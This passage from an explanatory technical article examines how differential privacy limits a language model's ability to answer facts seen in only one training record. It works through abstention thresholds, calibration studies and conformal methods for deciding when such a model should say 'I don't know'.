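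A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much. On AA-Omniscience, the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model as small as VaultGemma can therefore decline nearly every question it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues note that recognising ignorance can even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must judge whether it knows each answer.

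### Why a private model must decline singletons

Under DP at a strict ε, a model can't reliably decline questions about people missing from its data and still answer those about people mentioned in only one record. Let q be the probability that a model trained without the gardening club newsletter gives any date for the bookkeeper's birthday instead of abstaining. Let q′ be the same probability for a model trained with the newsletter. Giving a date is one possible outcome of training and questioning the model, so the privacy inequality applies:

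q′ ≤ e^ε × q + δ.

Suppose the developer trains the model to abstain on unseen facts 99% of the time, so q is 1%. At ε = 2, q′ is at most 7.4%, so the model must abstain on the bookkeeper's birthday at least 92.6% of the time even though the newsletter was in its training data. If a model trained without the newsletter would spread its rare guesses evenly over the year, the model trained with it has at most a 0.02% chance of giving the right date.

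Relaxing the rule doesn't help. If the model answers 10% of questions about unseen facts, the privacy guarantee allows it to answer up to 74% of questions about singletons. But its chance of giving the bookkeeper's correct date is still about 0.2%, so nearly all the additional answers would be false.

The proof of the singleton-rate theorem by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that a birthday missing from the data can't affect the trained model. Under a strict ε, a singleton can barely affect the model either. If a model reliably answered questions about singletons in its data and declined all others, its answers would reveal which records it had trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) describes an attack that uses this difference between a relevant answer and "I don't know" against retrieval systems.

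Facts stated in many records escape this limit, and at ε = 8 even facts stated in only one record partly escape it. A model trained at that setting could in principle decline 90% of questions about birthdays absent from its training data and still give the bookkeeper's birthday about 80% of the time.

The model could also give a vaguer answer, such as the month alone. At ε = 2, one newsletter in the training data can raise the chance of naming the right month from 1/12 to as much as 62%. But a model that named a month for everybody would be wrong eleven times out of twelve about people missing from its data.

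### An example with 100 questions

Suppose users ask 100 questions, 60 about common facts and 40 about singletons with many possible answers. The accuracies in this example are assumed, not measured.

An ordinary model that always answers gets 58 of the 60 common questions and 20 of the singletons right. A private model at ε = 2 gets 54 of the common questions and none of the singletons right. If the questions were about birthdays, the privacy guarantee would allow fewer than one correct singleton answer on average. The private model has fairly high confidence in its answers to 50 of the common questions, of which 48 are right, and lower confidence in its answers to the other ten, of which six are right.

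At t = 0.5, the private model should answer all 60 common questions, because even its less certain answers have a 60% chance of being right. At t = 0.9, it should answer only the 50 for which it has fairly high confidence. The ordinary model in the last row can also identify most of the singletons it has not learned. It answers 20 singletons, 19 of them correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
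|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, always answers | 78 | 22 | 0 | 56 | −120 |
| Private, always answers | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 | −360 |
| Private, answers above 50% confidence | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Private, answers above 90% confidence | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| Ordinary, abstains when unsure | 77 | 3 | 20 | 74 | 50 |

Abstaining on the singletons removes 40 of the private model's 46 wrong answers and none of its right ones. The private model then gets 90% of its remaining answers right, compared with 78% for the ordinary model when it always answers. The stricter threshold raises the private model's share to 96%, the same as the ordinary model's when it abstains.

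The private model is then just as reliable when it answers, but it answers only 50 questions, while the ordinary model answers 80. Most of the difference comes from singletons that the ordinary model has learned. No threshold can recover those answers, because the private model hasn't learned them. But it could answer more of the common questions if better private training taught it those facts more reliably.

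The example assumes that the private model's confidence separates the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. If it were 95% confident of both a capital city and an invented birthday, the rule would allow both answers.

### Is a private model's confidence good enough?

In some ordinary language models, confidence guides abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

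For private models, the best evidence comes from image classifiers. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) begins with an artificial dataset of 1,000 points from one class and a single, distant point from another. Without privacy, a simple classifier labelled the distant point correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1, it mislabelled the point, and its confidence in the wrong label grew as ε fell. The privacy guarantee makes a classifier treat a singleton much as if it had never seen it, but that leads to abstention only if the classifier is unsure about unseen cases, which this one was not.

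Rabanser and colleagues then trained image classifiers on four standard datasets and let them abstain on the pictures where their predictions were least certain. The table shows, for the method that did best overall, the share of pictures a private classifier could label while matching the accuracy of a non-private classifier that labelled everything.

| Pictures | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
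| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Various objects (CIFAR-10) | 26% | 20% | 4% |

A less accurate classifier has to decline more pictures even if it declines only those it would get wrong. To account for this, Rabanser and colleagues compared each classifier with an ideal one of the same accuracy that declines its wrong answers first. The average shortfall from this ideal grew from 0.007 without privacy to 0.032 at ε = 1 on the clothing pictures, and from 0.009 to 0.152 on CIFAR-10. Private training therefore made the classifiers worse at singling out their wrong answers, as well as less accurate.

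These figures may exaggerate the loss for a well-trained private model, because the researchers used batches of only 128 pictures and private training works much better with large batches. The classifiers also had to divide all their confidence among at most a few dozen labels, whereas a language model can spread its probability over 365 dates or answer "I don't know".

The best-performing method measures how often checkpoints saved during training disagree with the final model, and gives later disagreements more weight. This uses no extra privacy budget, because the accounting for DP-SGD already covers every training step. Training five separate models and comparing their answers would use more of the budget, so each would need a smaller ε to keep the total the same.

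Asking a single private model the same question twice also does not weaken its privacy guarantee. If the model spread its guesses evenly over the year, two independent answers about an unknown birthday would agree only once in 365 attempts, so comparing them would catch nearly all the false dates. But this check fails if the model keeps giving the same false answer. Ramesh and colleagues' privately fine-tuned models repeated some invented details across texts, as did ordinary models.

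### Setting the threshold

Recalibration can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low, and it doesn't weaken a model's privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this rule, known as post-processing, for any computation on the output of a private algorithm. A developer can therefore test a finished private model on public questions, adjust its confidence or train it to abstain, and keep the same ε for the private records.

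Reusing the private training records for recalibration adds to the privacy loss, while setting some aside, as Zhang and colleagues did, leaves fewer for training. Across seven tasks on text and images, private recalibration reduced the calibration error about threefold on average. It worked almost as well as recalibration without noise, probably because it fits only a few numbers.

Recalibration is less useful when a model's confidence scores don't distinguish correct answers from invented ones. If a model gives 95% confidence to both a correct capital city and an invented birthday, a simple correction might lower both scores to 60%, but they would still be equal, so no confidence threshold could accept the capital and reject the birthday.

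Some methods offer a guarantee about the error rate among the answers a model gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one that tests many thresholds for abstaining on a set of questions with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates a cautious upper estimate of this error rate. It then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the estimate below a chosen limit.

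That error rate differs from the one other methods control, which is the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer. If a model answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong, only 5% of all questions lead to a wrong answer, but half of the answers users receive are wrong.

The guarantees also depend on the test questions resembling those that users ask. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted its confidence measure on TriviaQA, applied it to Natural Questions, and points out that no comparable guarantee holds after such a change. The problem is likely to be worse for a hospital that calibrates a model on public trivia and then uses it for questions about patient records. Private records would match those questions better, but calibrating on them would again risk exposing private information. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies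 methods that return a set of possible answers, and notes that dividing the data and adding noise make these sets wider and less informative. A set containing most days of the year would hardly help a user who asked for someone's birthday.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that training a model to admit ignorance can make it too cautious. They instead propose a method, applied after training, for deciding when to abstain, with guarantees on both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. In their experiments, 75% of the model's answers were correct, which would be enough at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.9.

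Nobody seems to have published a test of abstention training on a differentially private language model. Ramesh and colleagues did not try it, though they expect it could reduce hallucination without eliminating it. VaultGemma would be a good candidate because a developer could train it to abstain using only public questions. The results should show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for common and rare facts, because a model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question.
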